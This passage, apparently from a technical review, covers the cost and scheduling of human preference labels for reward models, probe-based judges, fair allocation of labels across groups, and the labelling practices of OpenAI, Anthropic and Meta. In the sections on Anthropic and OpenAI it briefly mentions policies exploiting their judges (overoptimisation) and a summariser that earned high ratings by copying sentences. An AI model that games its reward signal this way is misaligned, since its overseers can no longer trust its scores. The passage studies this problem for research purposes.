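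Liu and colleagues also report that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 per cent of an early 16-million-pair version of the data, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The 290,000 pairs came from the finished mixture, so the filters that selected them had already drawn on human labels from the whole project. The small share of the training data therefore doesn't show that a developer could curate the same pairs with 1.8 per cent of those human labels.

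Liu and colleagues say that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, but the human share was smaller than that figure suggests. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a per cent of the final 26 million pairs. At their estimate of 10 to 70 cents per label, these would cost between \$8,000 and \$84,000 in total. These totals exclude human labels that came with the public data.

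The finished reward models were also used to train policies. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training against the new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 40.9, while training against its predecessor lowered it to 31.6. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average rose from 40.0 to 52.3 with the new reward model and to 45.9 with the old one. Better curation evidently improved the policies too. No run used a reward model trained on human labels for all the pairs, so it is unknown how close these results came to those of full human labelling.

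### A recipe for the budget

Liu and colleagues turn their experience into a budgeting rule. If a human label costs $c_H$, a guided language-model label $c_{L1}$ and a second-stage check $c_{L2}$, the total is about

$$B\approx c_H\,|D_{\text{gold}}|+c_{L1}\,|D_{\text{silver}}|+c_{L2}\,|D_{\text{stage 2}}|.$$

The developer picks a target benchmark score and uses the project's scaling curve to find how many curated pairs it requires. The developer budgets for human labels first, then spends what is left on the two cheaper kinds. Spending stops when another million curated pairs would raise the score by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points.

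Their example has a budget of \$50,000, with human labels at 50 cents each, guided labels at 5 cents and second-stage checks at 1 cent. The whole budget would buy 100,000 human labels. They suggest buying 50,000 instead and spending the other \$25,000 on 500,000 guided labels and several million checks. However, the guided labels alone would cost \$25,000, leaving nothing for the checks. Splitting that sum equally between the two would pay for 250,000 guided labels and 1.25 million checks.

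The scaling curve is also a weak guide to how many human labels to buy, because it relates the score to the number of curated pairs rather than human labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that on the order of 100,000 human labels is enough, which is about what their project seems to have used. They did not repeat the whole process with 10,000 or 50,000, so the smallest sufficient number could be much lower.

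### Training a judge on a few hundred human labels

Some 2026 work trains a probe on only a few hundred human labels. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict human preferences from a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a response. The language model itself stays unchanged. If the activations already separate good responses from bad ones, the probe can learn from few labels.

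In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight language models on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part contains pairs in which the worse response looks better. The models' stated verdicts matched the human labels on only 46 per cent of these pairs, even after averaging over both orders of the two responses. Probes on the same models' activations reached 85 per cent. Length explains part of the probes' accuracy, since always choosing the shorter response would score 80 per cent. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 69 per cent, compared with 51 per cent with shuffled labels.

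They also compared methods that each had the same 256 human labels, using six judges and four benchmarks. The probe agreed with people on 68 per cent of pairs on average. The judges' verdicts agreed on 57 per cent, or 60 per cent when averaged over both orders of the responses. Telling the judge to ignore length and position gave 62 per cent. Nearly all of the probe's advantage came from benchmarks where length predicts the human label. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, where length does not predict the label, the probe agreed with people on 56 per cent of pairs and the order-averaged verdict, which needs no human labels, on 58 per cent. They suggest checking how well length predicts the human labels before training a probe, which is likely to be worthwhile if length alone predicts at least 75 per cent of them.

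Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained small policies by DPO on different labels for the same pairs and tested how often the policies ranked held-out pairs as people had. On adversarial LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 46 per cent with labels from a judge's verdicts, 79 per cent with probe labels and 83 per cent with human labels. The scores with probe and human labels are close, but a policy that had learned only to favour short responses would score about the same, so the test can't distinguish a preference for quality from one for brevity.

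Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) test training more directly in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They trained a probe on 500 human labels from HH-RLHF and used it to label 50,000 pairs, 100 for each human label. They then trained policies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the probe's labels.

The probe agreed with the human labels on about 58 to 62 per cent of held-out pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif consider this close to the ceiling, because two annotators agree on only about 63 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs. The ceiling is probably higher, because a perfect judge would match about 75 per cent of the labels by the earlier calculation for noisy annotators.

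Even at this accuracy, the silver labels were useful for training. With DPO, and with a language model comparing the outputs, the policy trained on silver labels clearly beat one trained directly on the same 500 human labels for two of the five models. The differences for the other three were small enough to be chance. The silver-label policy was about even with one trained on 1,000 human labels, and it lost to one trained on 2,500 for every model. Galatolo and Beloucif put the break-even point between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. The lower end fits their figures better, so the 50,000 silver labels made 500 human labels roughly as useful as 1,000.

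Four people also compared responses from some of the trained policies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy trained on probe labels won and lost, as judged by these people and by the automated judge. The rest were ties. IPO (identity preference optimisation) is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards instead of widening it without limit, so wrong labels should do less damage.

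| Policy and method | Compared with training on | People: won / lost | Automated judge: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | 50,000 human labels | 21.7 / 60.9 | 24.0 / 67.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 50,000 human labels | 20.9 / 65.1 | 33.6 / 60.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | 50,000 human labels | 76.2 / 19.0 | 34.4 / 44.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | 50,000 random labels | 42.0 / 28.0 | 36.0 / 32.8 |
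| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 50,000 random labels | 28.1 / 28.1 | 39.2 / 32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | 50,000 random labels | 52.6 / 26.3 | 28.2 / 53.8 |

With DPO, models trained on probe labels clearly lost to models trained on 50,000 human labels. Gemma did better with probe labels than with random labels, while Llama tied, although Galatolo and Beloucif describe DPO as clearly beating random labels. Human evaluators compared only 250 pairs of responses, about 40 per row of results, so even Gemma's lead could be due to chance. The automated judge compared 500 pairs per row and also favored probe labels only slightly over random labels.

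The IPO results are harder to trust. People preferred the policy trained on probe labels to the one trained on 50,000 human labels by 76 to 19, but the automated judge preferred the latter. People and the judge also disagreed about IPO on random labels. A policy with 100 times as many human labels should not have lost so badly unless something went wrong in its training, and some other IPO runs in the same study did produce degenerate text. These comparisons are therefore not good evidence that IPO tolerates wrong labels better than DPO, though it may well do so.

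DPO lost fewer comparisons when trained with label smoothing, which allows for wrong labels by treating each label as correct only with a set probability. With strong smoothing, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's losses to a model trained on 50,000 human labels fell from 63 to 33 per cent of comparisons. Its wins rose only from 17 to 25 per cent, because many of the losses became ties.

### Whose labels to buy

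People differ in what they prefer, so anyone spending a label budget also has to decide whose labels to buy. A judge can have a high average agreement rate and still fail a minority of users. Suppose 90 per cent of users belong to one group and 10 per cent to another, the members of each group agree among themselves, and the two groups prefer opposite responses on 40 per cent of pairs. A judge that always sides with the larger group agrees with users 96 per cent of the time on average, but with the smaller group only 60 per cent of the time.

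A judge that made random mistakes on 4 per cent of pairs for everyone would have the same average error rate but do far less harm in training, because its mistakes would not all favour one group. A random check is unlikely to measure the problem well. Among 100 gold labels, about ten would come from the smaller group, too few to estimate its agreement rate to better than about 15 percentage points. Selecting pairs by the judge's uncertainty may also miss the contested ones, because a judge trained mostly on the larger group's labels can be confident about them.

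Preference training may make a language model a worse judge for some groups. Galatolo and Beloucif examined activations on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people of many backgrounds. Preferred and rejected responses had clearly different average activations in pre-trained models, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the publicly released chat versions, which had gone through preference training. Human labels from a group are therefore most useful where a ready-made judge is least reliable at predicting that group's preferences.

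Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, developed a rule for dividing a human budget among people. For person $i$, let $U_i$ be one minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for that person's preferences. A human label has no error, while a silver label has the error of the model's predicted probability. The rule chooses which labels to buy so as to maximise

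$$J=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant and $w_i$ is the priority that the developer gives to person $i$. With equal weights and $\rho=1$, this maximises the average of $U_i$. A lower $\rho$ gives more weight to people whom the silver labels represent badly. The value of buying person $i$'s label on pair $j$ is approximately proportional to

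$$s_{ij}\,w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the expected error of the silver label. At $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the values used in the main experiments, correcting a given error counts about twice as much for someone at $U=0.75$ as for someone at $U=0.90$.

The developer can't know $s_{ij}$ before buying the label, so Ding and colleagues estimate it using three other language models. If the labelling model gives a response a 90 per cent chance of winning and the others average 20 per cent, the expected squared error is 0.65. If all four models give it 50 per cent, the expected squared error is 0.25. The rule therefore favours pairs on which the labelling model seems confidently wrong over those on which it is unsure. But if all the models share a bias against a group, the estimate won't detect it.

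Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the average can leave one group badly represented even when the budget could have met every group's needs. In a small example, two groups have 100 pairs each, with average silver-label errors of 0.30 and 0.35, and the developer can buy 100 human labels. Giving them all to the second group maximises the average but leaves the groups with scores (one minus average label error) of 0.70 and 1.00. An even split gives 0.85 and 0.825, which lowers the average by only about one point, from 0.85 to 0.8375, and raises the lowest score by more than twelve.

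To test the rule in training, they used four collections of fictional user profiles with synthetic preferences and simulated buying 20 per cent of the labels. A 4-billion-parameter model supplied the remaining labels, and they trained the same model as the policy with DPO. They set $\rho=-5$ and gave double weight to a random tenth of the profiles. They then measured how accurately the policy predicted preferences on new comparisons, both for profiles in the training data and for new ones. The purchased labels closed 75 to 86 per cent of the accuracy gap between training on silver labels alone and training on true labels alone. Choosing pairs by the labelling model's uncertainty, with the same priorities, closed 40 to 49 per cent of it.

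The priorities strongly affected whose labels the rule bought but barely changed the trained policy. At $\rho=1$, doubling the weight of the favoured tenth directed more than a third of the budget to them and raised their $U$ by 9 to 10 percentage points. Yet in the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the priorities, no measure of the trained policy on profiles from the training data varied by more than 0.13 points across them, while the gain over buying labels at random was at least 0.37 points. This is possibly because a single policy generalises from one person's labels to others with similar preferences. If so, a group whose preferences resemble nobody else's would depend more on its own share of the budget, and these collections may have contained no such group.

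Thirteen people also ranked responses by how well they suited the profiles, without knowing which policy had written each one. The policy with 20 per cent true labels had an average rank of 2.30, against 2.31 for the one trained entirely on true labels and 2.75 for random selection. The fully labelled policy came first more often, in 38 per cent of cases against 27 per cent. The raters judged on behalf of fictional users, so their rankings don't show whether real members of a minority would be satisfied.

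## Training reports of developers: how often human labels were collected

Developers' reports can show that a labelling schedule works at scale with real annotators. They rarely show that it worked better than another schedule, because developers usually change the model, the data and the training settings between rounds.

Four projects from 2019 to 2023 describe their labeling schedules in detail. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels continuously while the policy trained (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues then switched to large batches (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues updated the judge and the policy about once a week (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Meta collected labels in weekly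 batches on a much larger scale (*Llama 2*, 2023).

| Project | Human labels | Collection | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 in the largest runs | Continuous | 19 new judges during policy training |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | Large batches, no fixed timetable | Four successive judges |
| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 | Two early stages, then about five weeks of continuing collection | New judge and policy about weekly in the last stage |
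| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | 14 batches, collected weekly | Five successive policies |

The first row's labels are not quite comparable with the rest, because its annotators chose the best of four responses instead of the better of two.

### Why OpenAI gave up continuous collection

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They bought some labels before policy training and the rest during it, with more of them early on. Once the policy had completed a fraction $u$ of its training, they required a fraction

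$$1-(1-u)^2$$

of the later labels. Half of these therefore had to arrive in the first 29 per cent of training, and three quarters in the first half. If labels fell behind, policy training paused. Each new judge started again from the original language model and trained on all the labels so far.

For comparison, they trained other policies with the same number of labels, all for responses from the original model. On two tasks about style, where the policy had to continue a story cheerfully or descriptively, the schedule made no difference. With 5,000 labels each, annotators preferred the continuously trained policy 50 per cent of the time on one task and 52 per cent on the other. On summaries, with 60,000 labels, they preferred it for 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit, which does not match its table of results.)

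The summary results favour continuous collection, but each policy came from a single training run, and runs varied a lot. On Reddit posts, the continuously trained policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time. Extra labels should not make a policy worse, so chance can apparently move a result ten points from 50 per cent. The advantage of 14 or 15 points for continuous collection on both datasets is therefore little more than suggestive.

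The style tasks may have shown no difference because they needed little data. Performance was similar with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels. The original model probably also wrote enough cheerful and descriptive sentences that its first pairs covered what the judge had to learn.

Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless decided to use batches in future. Continuous collection tied labelling, judge training and policy training into one system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run. It also made the labels harder to check, because by the time the annotation company identified a poor worker, the judge could already have trained on some of that worker's labels.

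Annotators preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts, but the policy had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles. The researchers suspect that some annotators checked mainly for copying because it was quick, and they say that collecting labels continuously contributed to their failure to notice. They also cite a 2016 dialogue study in which batched and continuous training performed similarly in simulation.

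### Large batches

Stiennon and colleagues trained four successive judges, each on all the labels collected so far, which numbered about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700. The batches were uneven because the team had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. Fewer than a quarter of the final labels involved a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so collection was far from on-policy. Most of the others compared a human-written summary with one from a model trained to imitate human summaries, or compared two summaries from such models.

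Label quality was much better than in the earlier project. Annotators agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of a sample of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). But the team had also trained the annotators more carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and given them regular feedback. Batches made this closer supervision easier, but the results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

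Annotators' standards may change when a developer collects labels over several rounds. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a fixed model in most batches. The share of wins for each side stayed roughly constant. Without such a check, a developer could mistake a change in the annotators for a change in the policy.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

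Bai and colleagues moved to weekly updates because their judges were less reliable on high-scoring responses, which were rare in the early data. They used their best policies to write responses for annotators to compare, added the new labels to the old ones, trained a new judge and a new policy, and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they showed annotators responses from several versions of the policy at once.

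This stage produced 22,000 labels, roughly 4,400 a week, and made up 14 per cent of the total. The team had already collected 86,000 labels on the initial model's responses. Another 54,000 came from a stage in which a judge picked the best of several responses, usually 16, before annotators saw them.

The resulting policy did better than one trained without the weekly labels, but it also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. For a fairer comparison, Bai and colleagues trained two judges on about 44,000 helpfulness labels each, one using only labels on the initial model's responses and the other using an equal mixture of labels from all three stages. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained against the second judge.

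This is good evidence that labels on better responses are worth more, but it does not test weekly updates. Two thirds of the mixture came from the earlier stages, and a single later batch might have worked as well. The two policies also took different numbers of labels to produce. To obtain the mixture, the team had collected 118,000 helpfulness labels in total and used some of them to train the judges and policies behind the later responses. The researchers add that their annotators probably improved during the project, which could have made the later labels better regardless of the policy.

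Weekly updates did not eliminate overoptimisation. As the policy trained, the judges' predictions still did not match annotators' preferences, and the researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

One of their other experiments suggests a cheap way to decide when to buy more labels. They split their early data in half, trained a judge on each half, and trained a policy against one of the judges. The two judges' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 responses. After that, the judge used in training gave higher scores than the other. A developer could treat such a gap as a sign that the policy has begun to exploit its judge. The lack of a gap would be weaker evidence that it hasn't, since two judges trained on the same kind of data can make the same errors.

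### Later labels are noisier

Responses labelled late in training are more relevant, but they are also harder to compare. The researchers in Stiennon's team agreed on about 80 per cent of the easiest pairs, which each had one summary by a model and one by a human. They agreed on only about 65 per cent of the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning. If all the pairs within each group were equally difficult, these rates would mean that a researcher picked the better summary about 89 per cent of the time on the easy pairs and 77 per cent on the hard ones.

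Agreement also fell across stages in Anthropic's data, where the final judge agreed with annotators on 74 per cent of held-out pairs from the initial model, 70 per cent from the second stage and 67 per cent from the weekly stage. A falling agreement rate therefore does not prove that a judge is getting worse, because the pairs may be getting closer in quality. A developer can check by having two annotators label some of the same pairs. If the annotators also agree less often than before, the pairs are probably harder.

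To make the pairs more varied, Meta sampled the two responses from different versions of the model, with different amounts of randomness. Annotators chose the response they preferred and recorded how strongly they preferred it. Meta's helpfulness judge chose the same response as the annotator on 81 per cent of pairs where the annotator marked one response "significantly better", but on only 55 per cent of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure".

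### Meta's batches

The average batch for Llama 2 had about 101,000 labels, more than Anthropic collected on its initial model's responses. At \$1 per label, the lower end of Lambert's 2026 prices, the whole collection would cost \$1.4 million. Meta said it collected new labels before each new policy because a judge's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's responses change. Meta's judges were still improving with more data at the end of the project.

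When batches are large, testing the judge takes only a small share of the labels. Meta held back 1,000 labels from each batch, about 1 per cent of the average batch, which is enough to measure accuracy with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Meta also used both the new and the previous policy to write responses for the next batch. The same labels then trained the judge and showed whether the new policy was better than the old one, so the comparison needed no extra labels.

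The policies improved over the five versions. By the third, Meta's own learned judges preferred Llama 2's responses to ChatGPT's on both helpfulness and safety. GPT-4, a more neutral judge, preferred the last version to ChatGPT more than 60 per cent of the time. Human evaluators, who were given a different set of prompts, saw less of a difference. They preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36 per cent of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5 per cent, and rated the rest as ties.

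None of this improvement can be attributed to the weekly schedule alone, because the number of labels also grew with each version and Meta changed its training method. Meta trained the first versions only on the responses that the judge scored highest out of several samples, and later added PPO.

Up to the third version, Meta trained each policy only on the best responses from the version before it. The third version became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but it gives no figures. A policy trained only on its latest responses can apparently lose skills that those responses no longer show.

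*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six rounds of post-training and collected new preference labels in each. Meta trained the reward model on all the labels so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. This fits the earlier experimental results, in which pooling old and new labels improved the judges, while old gold pairs were less useful for training the policy directly. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their alignment data, therefore goes too far when it reports finding no information in Meta's later work about how it used human preferences for training.

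Meta sometimes collected human labels on responses from a related model instead of the current policy. It trained a separate multilingual model and used it to collect human annotations in other languages until the main model had finished pre-training. It did much the same for code, with a specialist model that it kept using in later rounds. This let annotation begin earlier and gave the annotators better responses to judge in these fields.

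### Evidence on practice since 2025

Developers have continued to collect human preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports collecting them week by week for about nine months, and Lambert's account of weekly deliveries suggests that batches were still normal in 2026. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open dataset of human preference labels for several kinds of task and several languages. But a published dataset is a single fixed batch for anyone who downloads it. Unless users collect more labels, they will train a static judge, and the labeled responses will come from other models.

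Language models now do much of the judging. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a language model either labels pairs to train a reward model or scores the policy's responses directly. Many of these judges follow a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. According to the survey, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used explicit criteria for success and tool use both to generate data and to train the policy for its 2025 model, Kimi K2.

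With rubrics, a person can write a criterion once and a model can apply it to any number of responses, whereas a preference label covers only one pair. According to the survey, rubric-based rewards still depend on human standards. In medicine, for example, patient records, conversations and the rubric determine which responses the judge learns to score highly. Rubric scores can also fail to separate responses to the same prompt. Some methods then have a language model compare the responses repeatedly and use an algorithm to convert the results into rewards.

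A strict machine judge can also distort the training data. For Llama 3, Meta used earlier versions of the model to check code for correctness and style, and kept only responses that passed both checks. Benchmark results fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult problems. Meta recovered the loss by revising responses to the hardest problems until they passed.

These judges can be updated during training. *Cooper* updated its judge on math problems with checkable answers, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes related research methods. One trains a judge by reinforcement learning with rewards from fixed rules. Another, EvoRubrics, trains the policy together with the model that writes the rubrics.

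Developers would benefit most if updating a judge on checkable tasks also made it better at judging tasks that no program can check, such as essays or advice. *Cooper* provides no evidence of this, because it trained and tested its policies only on mathematics. A judge that learns to spot wrong calculations may also judge factual claims more carefully in general, but it gets no new information about which of two correct answers people would find clearer or more useful.

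It is also unclear how many developers update their judges during reinforcement learning. Explicit criteria like those of Kimi K2 work with either a fixed judge or one that keeps learning, so their use does not show which kind a developer has. Research methods such as EvoRubrics show that joint training is possible, but they are not evidence that the developers of large models have adopted it.

Even developers who publish their schedules for collecting feedback have left open which schedule is best. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of feedback for an agent that builds towers in a simulated world, starting with 55,000 recorded attempts. The paper lists how best to alternate between training and collecting feedback as a question for further research.
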